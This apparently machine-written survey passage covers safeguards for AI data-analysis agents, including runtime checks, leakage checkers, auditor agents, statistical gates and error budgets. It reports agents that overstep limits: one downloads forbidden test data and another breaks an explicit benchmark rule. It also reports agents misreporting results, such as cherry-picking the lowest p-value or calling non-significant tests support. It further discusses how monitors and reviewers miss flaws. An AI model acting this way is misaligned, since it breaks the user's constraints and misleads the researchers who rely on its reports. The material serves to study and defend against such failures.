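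DAComp shows how qualities other than accuracy can affect a total score. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 earned almost the same share of the accuracy points (33.6% and 33.0%), but their totals were 41.9 and 34.3. Most of the gap came from readability and analytical depth, which the judge scored by comparing the reports with five others. Someone who wants a clear report may prefer Kimi-K2, but its higher total does not mean its numbers are more often right.

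Average step scores also make incomplete work look better than it is. On AstaBench's research projects, the best agents completed about 70% of the steps on average, but no agent completed every step in more than 5% of projects.

The opposite rule is to pass an analysis only if it meets every item, as in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026). A fatal flaw then always fails the analysis, but so does a missing chart if the rubric requires one. The rule also magnifies judge error. With 13 items and a judge that is right on each item 92% of the time, a flawless analysis would pass only 34% of the time.

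Separate verdicts avoid much of this problem. An evaluation can require a pass on the few items that decide whether the result is valid, such as leakage, the estimand and the treatment of dependent observations. It can then give ordinary scores for presentation and completeness. With three required items, the same judge would pass a flawless analysis 78% of the time (0.92³). LeakBench already reports its checks this way.

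Measuring the judge's own performance also takes two figures. If 90 of 100 analyses are sound, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate but catches no flaws. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* therefore reports the share of correct outputs that pass and the share of flawed outputs that fail. A judge that passes everything would score 100% and 0%.

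## Enforced workflows and reviewer agents

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, describe a research agent that downloaded test data for a protein-prediction task, although its instructions forbade this. A second agent later traced the download in the logs. The researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the download and reran the work from there. The episode involved three kinds of control:

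| Control | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The prompt forbids the use of test data. | The agent may ignore it. |
| Enforced rule | The software blocks the download. | It covers only what its designers expected. |
| Advice from a second model | An auditor reports the download. | It may miss a fault or flag sound work. |

Instructions alone often fail, as when DeepSeek V3 broke LeakBench's explicit rule and the eye-clinic agent departed from its plan.

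### How RADAR checks an analysis

Yan and colleagues built RADAR, a runtime, which is software that carries out an agent's operations. (It is unrelated to the RADAR benchmark of faulty tables.) An analysis goes through five steps:

1. Before any question arrives, a program profiles each file. It records the columns, typical values and their location, such as a sheet in a workbook, and whether it inspected the whole file or only part. It also groups related files, such as one file per year.
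2. When a user asks a question, a language model lists the information needed. A keyword search ranks the groups of files, the model selects some, and the system retrieves relevant rows and passages with their locations.
3. The agent submits each operation in a fixed form that names its inputs and settings. There are eight types of operation, including loading a table, inspecting columns, running a database query, running Python and submitting an answer.
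4. The runtime compares a proposed query with what it has recorded about the inputs. If they conflict, it rejects the query and explains why.
5. After a query runs, the runtime looks for suspicious results. If a join returns no rows, for example, the agent receives a diagnosis and decides whether the empty result is correct.

The record of how much the system inspected matters in step 4. Suppose a query selects rows where the country is "United States", but the agent has seen only "USA" and "Canada" in that column. RADAR rejects the query only if it has a complete list of the column's values, which requires

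number of different values listed = number of different values in the column.

If the agent has seen only a preview, "United States" might appear further down, so the runtime lets the query through.

RADAR also caught the faulty merge of two top-five rankings that produced 25 rows. It detected that both tables had several rows and that the agent had given no pairing condition, so it prompted the agent to supply one or confirm that the merge should include every combination. The agent then paired the entries by rank.

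The runtime does not assess whether the agent understood the question. It also skips a check if it cannot interpret the query's structure or lacks the necessary observations.

### Which errors RADAR prevented

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR on 1,054 tasks, using the same language model for both. The table breaks down by type the 405 silent errors from the audit of DS-STAR's 580 failed runs. The counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

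| Type of silent error | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection, such as the wrong years | 171 | 161 |
| Wrong transformation, such as a faulty join | 120 | 38 |
| Wrong calculation, wrong output or invented data | 114 | 90 |
| Total | 405 | 289 |

Faulty transformations account for 82 of the 116 errors that RADAR avoided. A program can detect many of these from table sizes and column values. The number of scope errors hardly fell, probably because detecting them requires understanding the question. They make up more than half of the remaining silent errors.

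RADAR also scored higher than the strongest of six other systems on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Best other system | RADAR | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench, agent must find the files | 53.2 | 72.3 | 35.9% |
| KramaBench, correct files supplied | 58.0 | 74.7 | 28.8% |
| DA-Code | 46.4 | 52.9 | 14.0% |
| DABStep | 32.9 | 52.4 | 59.3% |

The relative gain on DABStep is large partly because the other system's score was low. RADAR still failed almost half of the tasks. Its accuracy rose from 22.8% to 47.1% on the 378 hard tasks but fell from 86.1% to 80.6% on the 72 easy ones. That fall is four tasks and could be chance, or the checks may have interfered with simple work. The main results do not include a count of valid operations that RADAR rejected.

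The initial search for evidence also contributed to the improvement. Without it, silent errors rose from 289 to 409, about the same as with DS-STAR. Without the checks, feedback and automatic repairs, they rose to 377. Apparently, an agent that misunderstands its files at the start can make many errors that the later checks do not catch.

### MLE-STAR's leakage checker

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, describe an agent that builds prediction models for Kaggle competitions. Before the system runs any script to score it, a leakage checker does the following:

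1. It extracts the block of code that prepares the data.
2. A language model judges whether that block leaks information from the test set.
3. If the model finds a leak, it writes a corrected block, and the system puts this into the script.

The agent cannot skip the check, but the check still relies on a language model's judgement. In one example, a script combined the training and test rows and filled missing values with the median of the combined data. The checker rewrote the script to calculate the statistics from the training rows alone.

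The evidence for the checker comes from one competition, which involved predicting which passengers of a fictional spaceship disappeared. Without the checker, the agent's changes raised validation accuracy from 0.819 to 0.868 but lowered test accuracy from 0.803 to 0.734. The agent had built a variable from the outcome, and the test data did not include the outcome. In a separate experiment on the same competition, the complete system reached 0.809 test accuracy. This comparison suggests that the checker helps, but the experiments had different set-ups.

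Nam and colleagues do not report in their main results how often the checker misses a leak or raises a false alarm, which could lead it to damage correct code. The checker also reads only the block that prepares the data, so it could miss an agent that chooses its model by test score in another part of the script.

MLE-STAR has a similar checker for files that the agent ignored. In a competition to predict the properties of materials, the first script used only the main table. The checker added data on the materials' atomic structure, and the prediction error fell from 0.0591 to 0.0559.

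### How CONFIRM decides what an agent may report

*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to plan analyses of brain scans but not to decide which findings to report. For example, the system can test whether the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease.

1. The language model turns the question into an analysis plan. The plan states the estimand, the expected direction of the effect, the control variables, the datasets and the criteria for success.
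2. Before it reads any outcome data, the software locks the plan and calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone edited the plan.
3. Fixed scripts run the analysis.
4. Five fixed rules, called gates, check the result.
5. The language model drafts a summary, and a program discards any number that differs from the record.

| Gate | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Search history | The effect is still significant after correction for all recorded tests. |
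| Confounds | The model includes every recorded site, scanner or software variable that is associated with the predictor. |
| Power | The study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect. |
| Stability | At least 60% of a fixed set of alternative analyses agree. |
| Replication | The effect has the same direction and p < 0.05 in every replication dataset. |

A researcher chooses one of three standards before seeing the results. The Screen standard uses the first two gates, Replicate adds the replication gate, and Full uses all five.

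### What CONFIRM blocked

Wei and colleagues tested the system on 150 claims with a deliberate flaw, such as comparing patients with healthy people who had mostly been scanned at other hospitals. They also used 46 claims they had checked against published research, which supported 31 of them and did not support the other 15. The table shows the percentage of each set of claims that each method accepted.

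| Method | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Flawed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on effect size and power | 65 | 40 | 38 |
| p < 0.05 in every dataset | 52 | 13 | 28 |
| One GPT-5.5 reviewer | 55 | 20 | 29 |
| Three GPT-5.5 reviewers, all must agree | 48 | 13 | 23 |
| CONFIRM, Screen | 61 | 40 | 3 |
| CONFIRM, Replicate | 48 | 13 | 1 |
| CONFIRM, Full | 48 | 13 | 0 |

CONFIRM's Full standard did no better than the three reviewers on the claims checked against published research. It did better on the flawed claims, but almost all of that advantage was on the 42 in which groups came from different sites. The three reviewers accepted 33 of these 42, although the evidence they received showed the association between site and group. They accepted only about one of the other 108 flawed claims.

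The Full standard accepted 24% of the flawed claims when Wei and colleagues removed its confound gate. Removing the search-history or stability gate changed nothing, because other gates rejected the same claims. The flawed claims were designed to violate particular requirements, so CONFIRM's score on them does not show how well it would handle a flaw that no gate covers.

### Valid findings that CONFIRM may have lost

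The larger set of claims checked against published research also covers patterns across the whole brain. The Full standard withheld 30 (59%) of the 51 supported claims in this set. Wei and colleagues point out that 26 of these 30 failed to replicate in a second dataset, so they see most of the withheld claims as describing effects that do not hold in the available data.

This explanation is plausible, but it does not show that the claims were false. Even a study with 80% power misses a true effect one time in five, and a replication on a smaller dataset would miss it more often. The strict standard therefore probably blocked some true findings along with some false ones.

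CONFIRM's approvals were also not very stable. When Wei and colleagues retested 65 approved claims on new data, only 16 (25%) passed all five gates again. Many failed because the new datasets were smaller, and 41 of the 65 (63%) still passed the replication gate. Of the claims that CONFIRM had withheld, 3% passed all five gates and 15% passed the replication gate, so its verdicts were informative.

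An agent can revise a withheld claim, though it may not change the question, the datasets or the pass criteria. In one case, CONFIRM withheld a claim that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The hospital scans had gone through four versions of the same processing software, and the version was associated with age. The agent proposed three revisions:

- It added the software version to the model, and the claim passed.
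- It added the version and replaced the ventricles with a pattern across six brain regions, which also passed.
- It added the version but kept only people aged 65 or over. The system rejected this before running it, because that age group was not on the permitted list.

Both successful revisions held up on data the search had not used, but the original claim did not. Across 215 withheld claims, 17% of the revisions tested on such data held up when the agent was told which gate had failed, compared with 7% when it was told only that the claim had failed. Specific feedback also helped in LeakBench's repair loop.

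### Brain Researcher's hard and soft constraints

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, built another system for brain imaging, called Brain Researcher. It leaves more decisions to people than CONFIRM does. A researcher normally approves the plan before the analysis runs, and the software distinguishes two kinds of constraint:

- A hard constraint is a condition for validity. For example, the software blocks a prediction study with no record of which people belong to which cross-validation fold. It also requires a change if the analysis selects variables outside cross-validation.
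- A soft constraint covers a choice that experts dispute, such as whether to remove the average signal of the whole brain. The software allows either choice but asks for results both ways or a warning in the report.

Brain Researcher can mark a claim as "qualified", whereas a pass-or-fail rule would have to accept or reject it. One schizophrenia study tested whether patients differ from healthy people more in the connections between brain networks than in the connections within them. They did in every analysis that used either of two connectivity measures, but not in any analysis that used either of two others, so the system recorded the claim as dependent on the measure.

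The system refused to treat two other results as confirmed. In a study of cocaine use with 138 people, the data did not support five predicted associations, and a search through 70 further combinations found none that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A comparison of brain activity across cultures had only six to eight studies per group, below the recommended minimum of 17. Nobody knows the true answer in either case, so neither shows whether the system missed a valid finding.

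Chen and colleagues also tested the review rules on 60 prepared cases. The rules accepted none of the 16 invalid analyses and blocked none of the five valid ones. With only five valid cases, the true rate of wrongful blocks could still be about 50%. The test is also not independent, because the team assembled the cases after correcting an error in the rules.

In the schizophrenia study, a general-purpose coding agent took over after a server fault and counted every result with p < 0.05 as support for the hypothesis, even if the effect went in the opposite direction. Almost every comparison therefore appeared to support the hypothesis. The automated review missed the error, but a person found it by reading the code and the plots. After the correction, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis. The team then added a rule that checks the direction of the effect and a warning for when a general-purpose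 agent takes over.

### Auditors with access to the research record

DiscoveryAgent, the system that Queen and colleagues built, saves the code, data and reasoning of every step. A review agent comments on the work in progress, and separate audit agents can search the saved record and rerun analyses. To test the auditors, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a study of variable stars and altered 25 of them so that the results looked better. An auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 score of 0.965 with the full record. With the report alone it scored 0.268, which is lower than the 0.667 it would have scored by calling every claim false.

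How the record is organised also affects how many errors auditors find. The auditors found fewer errors when they examined two other research systems. One altered report was missing its warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose and evaluate a model. All three auditors who could have noticed this missed it because the evidence was spread across several experiments.

These tests mostly measure whether a report matches its record, so they may miss an invalid analysis that the agent reports accurately. Queen and colleagues likewise say that the scores do not measure scientific correctness.

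In a small experiment, eight human reviewers had an hour to find errors inserted into a paper. Four had the paper and code, and four also had the research record and an audit agent. The second group found an average of 3.5 inserted errors per person, compared with 0.25 in the first. Of the 33 problems the second group reported, 14 matched an inserted error, and the other 19 could be false alarms or real errors already in the paper. In one session, the agent withdrew an objection after the reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted it, so some of the benefit may depend on the reviewer's own knowledge.

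### Why most warnings can be false

A reviewer agent can detect most flaws and still give mostly false warnings, as the test by Luo and colleagues suggested. Suppose a somewhat better reviewer flags 83% of flawed analyses and 22% of sound ones. If 10% of analyses are flawed, then among 1,000 analyses:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Sound | 198 | 702 | 900 |
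| Total | 281 | 719 | 1,000 |

The probability that a flagged analysis is flawed is therefore

(0.10 × 0.83) / (0.10 × 0.83 + 0.90 × 0.22) = 83 / 281 ≈ 30%.

The review is still useful. A flag raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 30%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 17/719, or 2.4%, so a person with limited time should start with the flagged analyses. But a system that automatically tried to repair every flagged analysis would change 198 sound ones along with the 83 flawed ones.

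The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common flaws are. If half of the analyses were flawed, as in many tests of reviewers, 79% of flags would be correct. A reviewer can therefore look reliable in a test and produce mostly false warnings in ordinary use. The same applies to DiscoveryAgent's auditor. It would get its F1 score if it correctly flagged 96.5% of altered claims and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the others. At those rates, about 75% of its flags would be correct if only one claim in ten was false.

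Even if the reviewer in the example found every flaw, only 34% of its flags would be correct. For half to be correct at the original detection rate, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 22% to about 9%.

### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer could reduce false alarms if the system acted only when both reviewers flagged an analysis. If their errors were independent, both would flag 69% of the flawed analyses (0.83²) and 5% of the sound ones (0.22²), and 61% of the analyses flagged by both would be flawed. If the reviewers always agreed, only 30% would be flawed, the same as with one reviewer.

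Several reviewers running on the same model may give little protection, even when they have different roles. The CONFIRM study used three GPT-5.5 reviewers in the roles of a biostatistician, a neuroscientist and a methods expert, and any one of them could block a claim. They still accepted 79% of the claims with different sites. If their errors had been independent, each reviewer would have had to miss the problem about 92% of the time. They may all have been that unreliable, or they may have tended to miss it in the same cases.

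The same risk exists when a model reviews its own work, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did for some of the runs that Bertran and colleagues audited. MLE-STAR's checker also normally uses the model that wrote the code. A fixed rule about sites avoids this risk because it compares the recorded data with the variables in the statistical model, which doesn't require judging whether the claim is convincing.

### Rules that encode the wrong method

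A fixed rule applies even when it does not suit the analysis. CONFIRM's stability gate normally runs 24 alternative analyses and requires at least 15 to agree, but half of the 24 do not adjust for scanning site. If differences between sites hide a real effect, so that it appears only in the 12 analyses that adjust for site, the gate rejects the claim, even though the confound gate would require that adjustment. A plan can specify a different set of alternatives, but someone has to notice the problem before the analysis starts.

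The power gate has a similar problem. It checks whether the study could detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between groups, unless the plan gives another value. This requires about 175 people per group with a standard two-sided test. A study with 100 per group fails, even though it would almost certainly detect a difference of 0.8. No claim in the benchmark had an expected effect size from earlier research, so the gate used the default of 0.3 for all of them.

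Locking a plan also preserves its mistakes. If the language model chooses the wrong outcome, the hash shows only that nobody changed that choice later. RADAR avoids part of this problem by letting the agent confirm an unusual join or accept an empty result, but the agent may confirm something wrong.

A faulty rule affects every analysis it covers, whereas a language model may make a mistake in one run and not in the next. But people can read a rule, test it on known cases and correct it once for all later analyses, as Chen and colleagues did after they found the error in the direction of the effect.

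## Statistical guardrails against chance findings

An agent may run many analyses and choose one for its result, and reviewing that one analysis may not reveal the selection. Some guardrails therefore test the conclusion instead of the code. A null-data test shows whether the agent also reports effects in data that contain none. Repeating the analysis with other defensible specifications shows whether they lead to the same conclusion. An error budget limits how many false findings a long series of tests can produce.

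### Real data against shuffled data

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, ran an agent 200 times on each of 11 datasets from BLADE, a benchmark that pairs published data with research questions. The agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, answered each question on a scale from 0 for a strong no to 100 for a strong yes. Half of the runs used the real data, and half used data in which the researchers had shuffled each column separately, so that one school's class size might sit beside another school's test score. Shuffling removes any real association between columns.

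Within each half, the researchers tested five changes that should not affect the answer and ran the agent 20 times with each. They added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with neutral ones, swapped the column names, told the agent that the answer was probably yes, or told it that the answer was probably no. Swapped names could mislead a competent person too, but the type of change explained less than 6% of the variation in answers on every dataset.

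The answers then go through two checks:

- The Yes check tests whether the average answer on the real data is above 50. It draws 10,000 new samples from the 100 answers, with replacement, and the p-value is roughly the share of those samples with an average of 50 or less. The dataset passes if p < 0.05.
- The Overlap check compares the distribution of answers on the real data, f, with the distribution on the shuffled data, g. The overlap is ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx, which is 0 if the distributions are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. The dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

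| Question | Average, shuffled | Average, real | Overlap | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do attractive teachers get better ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
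| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check |
| Do group size and location decide contests between monkeys? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic readers? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
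| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
| Does children's tendency to follow a majority vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

Of the 11 datasets, five passed both checks and five failed both. The agent usually answered no on the five that failed both, so most of those runs made no false claim. Relying on one run is still risky, because a single run could answer yes on any of the datasets. For eight datasets, 5 to 10 runs were usually enough to get the same classification as all 100 runs, but the mortgage data needed almost all of them.

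Rewolinski and colleagues interpret the schools result as a positive answer that may not be grounded in the data. That seems too strong, because the average answer was 17 on the shuffled data and 56 on the real data. The two sets of answers overlap heavily mainly because answers on the real data varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20. This overlap is better evidence that the conclusion depends on the specification than that the agent was responding to noise.

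The Yes check also becomes easier to pass with more runs. If answers vary as much as they did on the mortgage data, an average answer of about 52.7 is enough to pass with 100 runs, and 51.4 is enough with 400. A small p-value here shows that the agent leans towards yes, but not that the evidence for the effect is strong.

In a test with simulated outcomes, all 11 datasets failed both checks when the outcome was pure noise. Adding signal made the answers more positive, except on two datasets where the effect was in the opposite direction to the one in the question. A user can also make the checks stricter by comparing the real data with data that contain a weak effect instead of none. When the effect in the comparison data explained 1% of the variation, the red-card and mortgage datasets no longer passed.

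### Positive answers on shuffled data

Even valid tests will give a few positive answers on shuffled data, but Rewolinski and colleagues found that two faults explained most of them.

The agent sometimes misread its significance tests. Its two tests on the shuffled data about affairs gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which are no evidence of an association, but it wrote that the data supported one and answered 80.

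In other runs, the agent tried several tests and chose the one with the lowest p-value. On the shuffled chimpanzee data, one model gave p = 0.31 for age, 0.14 for help and 0.012 for sex, while a second model gave no significant results. The agent answered 60, a weak yes, based on the result for sex.

An agent's estimate of a conclusion's stability does not replace repeated runs of the analysis. A second agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 similar analyses would give a more positive answer. The rank correlation between its estimates and the actual share was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

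### Errors that shuffling hides

Leakage can pass both checks. If an agent predicts deaths in hospital from length of stay, it will find a strong association in the real data and none after shuffling. The checks show that the association exists, but not that the variable would be available at the time of prediction.

Shuffling each column separately can also hide the error of analyzing dependent observations as if they were independent. In the earlier example of 20 clinics, an analysis that makes this error has a false-positive rate of about 29%. Shuffling scatters each clinic's outcomes among the others, so patients at the same clinic no longer resemble each other and the rate falls to about 5%. The agent would correctly answer no on the shuffled data but could still be misled by the real data. A better comparison would reassign the treatment between whole clinics and leave the outcomes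 where they are.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou used this kind of shuffling in their study of agents with opposing beliefs. They reassigned the immigration figures among groups of people surveyed in the same country and year, and left the survey answers unchanged. The average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration agents differed by 2.0 percentage points of support for welfare per percentage point of immigration on the real data, and by 0.8 points on the shuffled data. The choice of analysis alone can therefore create a gap.

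### The Agentic Bootstrap

The ordinary bootstrap resamples the data and repeats one analysis. The Agentic Bootstrap, which Miao, Pritchard and Zou developed, keeps the data fixed and resamples the analysis:

1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs and one neutral persona.
2. Each persona gets 20 separate agent runs. A run has ten rounds, and in each round the agent fits ten specifications after looking at its earlier results.
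3. The system records every specification, including those the agent would not have reported.
4. Another agent checks each specification for major errors and removes those that fail.

For the immigration question, this produced over 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 remained after screening. The opposing personas widen the search. Their results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged over the next nine.

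A reported result can then be compared with this collection. For a reported z-value t, the *m-value* is

m = 2 × min(share of specifications with z ≤ t, share with z ≥ t).

An m-value measures how unusual a result is among other analyses of the same sample, whereas a p-value concerns repeated samples. One human team reported z = −12.2, which had an m-value of 0.03, so about 1.5% of the specifications (66 of 4,392) had a z-value at least that low.

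The middle 95% of the specifications had z-values from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could give a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. Measured as effect sizes, this range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. The m-value is an estimate, and the researchers calculate its uncertainty by resampling whole runs because specifications from one run resemble each other.

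Miao, Pritchard and Zou applied the method to 897 specifications from 42 human teams. If the teams had picked at random from the agents' collection, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. The researchers see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting.

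Another explanation is that people use a wider range of methods. About 20% of the human specifications used a type of model that no agent had tried, and a wider range would produce more extreme results even without selection. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) found such a difference in a pilot study of stock-market data. All 150 agents fitted a trend by linear regression, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of human teams had chosen, though the wording of the instructions may have encouraged the agents' choice.

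The m-value depends on the agents, personas and prompts that produced the collection. When the researchers rebuilt the collection with Codex instead of Claude Code, the m-values of 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of 0.05. A low m-value does not show that a result is wrong. If most specifications omit an important control variable, the few correct ones will look extreme.

### Agentic multiverse analysis

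In the pilot study, many agents spent their time rediscovering the same choices. Gao and Xiao therefore designed a system that lists the choices once and then runs the combinations. It starts from a published paper with its data and code:

1. An agent records the paper's main claim for a person to review, and another reproduces the published estimate.
2. A third agent lists the choices an analyst could have made, such as the sample, outcome or control variables. It found between 138 and 266 options per paper.
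3. A separate agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It also chooses how to calculate significance before anyone has seen an estimate.
4. Another agent writes a fixed script that runs combinations of the valid options for the four to eight most important choices, plus a few questionable ones.
5. A reviewer agent checks the script, and the system withholds the results until the serious errors are gone.
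6. Two more agents compare the results with the paper's own claims and write a report.

The main measure is the *survival rate*, the share of specifications that give an effect in the published direction with p < 0.05. The system also calculates how much each analysis choice changes this rate. In one paper, the claim survived in 58% of specifications that used the published outcome definition and in 2% of those that used another definition, so the result depended largely on that choice.

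Gao and Xiao tested ten papers from a management journal. The tests covered 1,755 estimates and cost $28 to $96 per paper. The table shows six of the main results.

| Paper | Published direction | Survival rate | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | The effect is about half the published size |
| C | 95% | 3% | Significance depends on how the analysis allows for clustering |
| E | 22% | 0% | Most estimates point the other way |
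| F | 100% | 67% | The main result holds |
| H | 77% | 0% | No estimate is significant in a test based on the study's random assignment |
| J | 93% | 47% | Almost all surviving estimates fail a placebo test |

The main results of the other four papers had survival rates from 9% to 78%. This method can uncover invalid choices as well as choices the result is sensitive to, as Paper C shows. The treatment applied to whole areas, but Paper C clustered its standard errors by smaller units. Clustering by area raised the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.15.

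A low survival rate alone does not show that a finding is false. A small study may fail to reach significance in most specifications even if the effect is real, and the 0.05 threshold makes small differences in p-values look large. In another paper, 95% of estimates had the published direction but only 17% survived. Several ways of correcting a fault in its sample gave p-values between 0.051 and 0.098. The ten papers were also not a random sample, so their survival rates do not show how robust published research is in general.

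The result can depend heavily on which model runs the procedure. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated it and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For paper H, it chose a different significance test, and the survival rate was 38% instead of zero. For another paper, it never proposed the control for existing trends that the first system had included in every specification, and the survival rate rose from 10% to 46%.

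Running many specifications also cannot remove a bias that they all share. In paper J, 91 of 192 specifications supported the published claim, but 90 of those 91 also found an apparent effect before the treatment had happened, so the two groups evidently differed from the start. This placebo test could expose the problem only because the data covered the earlier period. If doctors give a drug mainly to sicker patients and nobody recorded severity, every specification will be biased, and they may all agree.

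### False discovery rate and alpha-investing

Neither method limits errors across a long series of different hypotheses. Suppose an agent tests 2,000 hypotheses at the 0.05 level, and 200 of them are true. It will get about 90 false positives from the 1,800 false ones. If each test has a 64% chance of detecting a real effect, the agent will also make about 128 correct discoveries. About 41% of its findings (90 of 218) will be false.

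The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false findings among all findings:

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)],

where V is the number of false discoveries and R is the total number of discoveries. The maximum avoids division by zero when there are none. Controlling this rate is less strict than a Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive and would require p < 0.000025 for 2,000 tests.

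Standard methods for controlling the false discovery rate need all the p-values at once, but an agent often chooses its next hypothesis after seeing the last result. *Alpha-investing* allows for this by drawing each test's significance threshold from a limited budget. Each test subtracts its threshold from the budget, and each discovery adds some back.

Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, uses a version called LORD. With a target rate of 0.05, a starting budget of 0.005 and a refund of 0.045, the threshold for test t is

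αₜ = 0.005γₜ + 0.045 × (sum of γₜ₋ₛ over all earlier discoveries s).

The γ values are fixed weights that add up to at most 1. The first three are 0.0535, 0.0116 and 0.0099, and the fourth is 0.0082. Sargsyan illustrates the method with an agent that tries to improve a program for classifying wines. These are its first four tests, with the remaining budget calculated from the same rule:

| Test | p-value | Threshold | Discovery? | Budget afterwards |
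|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New type of model | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes | 0.0497 |
| 2. Rescaled variables | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No | 0.0473 |
| 3. Different model setting | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes | 0.0917 |
| 4. Another type of model | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No | 0.0888 |

For test 1 there are no earlier discoveries, so the threshold is 0.005 × 0.0535 = 0.00027. The agent spends this amount, makes a discovery and receives 0.045. For test 2, the threshold is

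0.005 × 0.0116 + 0.045 × 0.0535 = 0.00247.

The p-value of 0.048 would pass the usual 0.05 threshold but fails this one. Test 3 is now two steps after the discovery, so its threshold is 0.005 × 0.0099 + 0.045 × 0.0116 = 0.00057. For test 4, both earlier discoveries count:

0.005 × 0.0082 + 0.045 × (0.0099 + 0.0535) = 0.00290.

If test 1 had failed, the threshold for test 2 would have been only 0.00006. An agent that tests poor hypotheses first therefore makes good ones harder to confirm later.

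The budget can exceed 0.05 because the method limits the share of discoveries that are false, not their number. A valid test of a false hypothesis produces a discovery with a probability equal to its threshold. The expected number of false discoveries is therefore the expected sum of the thresholds used to test false hypotheses. The formula keeps the sum of all thresholds at or below 0.05 × max(R, 1), so the limit on false discoveries rises in proportion to the total number of discoveries.

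### Code that cannot skip the budget

A correct formula does not help if an agent's code ignores it. Sargsyan therefore wrote the controlling program in Haskell, a language that rejects many kinds of faulty program before they run. Each hypothesis goes through the same steps:

1. The language model writes code that tries to improve the classifier, using only exploration data.
2. A fixed Python script loads validation rows reserved for this hypothesis and compares the new classifier with the old one.
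3. The script calculates a p-value with a permutation test. This test randomly swaps the two classifiers' errors on each row and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.
4. The Haskell program calculates the threshold from the earlier results, decides whether the finding is significant and updates the budget.

The last step is a single operation, so the agent cannot learn whether a result is significant without the test counting against its error budget, and it cannot compare the p-value with 0.05 instead of the required threshold.

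In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, the false discovery rate was 1.1% with the budget and 40.9% with a fixed threshold of 0.05. The budget also reduced the share of real effects found from 64% to 29%, or from about 128 to 58. Someone screening ideas for cheap follow-up experiments might reasonably accept more false findings to avoid that loss.

This simulation used valid p-values, but a separate experiment on the wine data initially did not. An earlier version of its script compared classifiers with a t-test that treated overlapping cross-validation folds as independent. The t-test gave p-values below 0.0001 for three of five changes, small enough to pass the budget's thresholds. With the permutation test on separate rows, the lowest p-value was 0.125 and the program reported no discoveries. In data with no effect, the t-test was significant 37% of the time and the permutation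 test 4.9%.

The valid test can miss real improvements because each hypothesis gets only a fraction of the validation rows. On the wine data, it missed the improvement in classification from rescaling the variables. On a larger simulated dataset, with about 720 validation rows per hypothesis, the program found all three real improvements and rejected two false ones.

Sargsyan also built a sandbox that removes the validation file from the environment where the agent's code runs. To test it, Sargsyan had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write programs, using a prompt that gave the file's location and told the model to load any validation data it could find. All 99 working programs read the file when run without the sandbox, and none could when run inside it. However, the main program does not yet use the sandbox, so the wine experiment relied on the agent not writing code that looks for the file.

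### Tests outside the budget

The program cannot check whether a comparison is fair. Sargsyan acknowledges that a language model could choose a weak starting classifier, which would make almost any change look like a real improvement.

The budget also covers only one series of tests. If none of the hypotheses is true, the starting budget of 0.005 limits the chance of any false discovery to 0.5%. If a user runs 20 series, each with a new budget, and reports only the successful one, that limit rises to about 10%. CONFIRM's search-history gate has the same weakness because it corrects only for recorded tests.

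An agent can bypass the budget even without running an extra test. In the earlier minimum-wage example, the agent printed estimates for teenagers and adults, then tested only the larger one. Sargsyan's reserved validation rows would prevent this, because chance patterns in the exploration data would not carry over to them. But many analyses use the same rows for exploration and testing, and the budget would then count one test when the agent had effectively made two.
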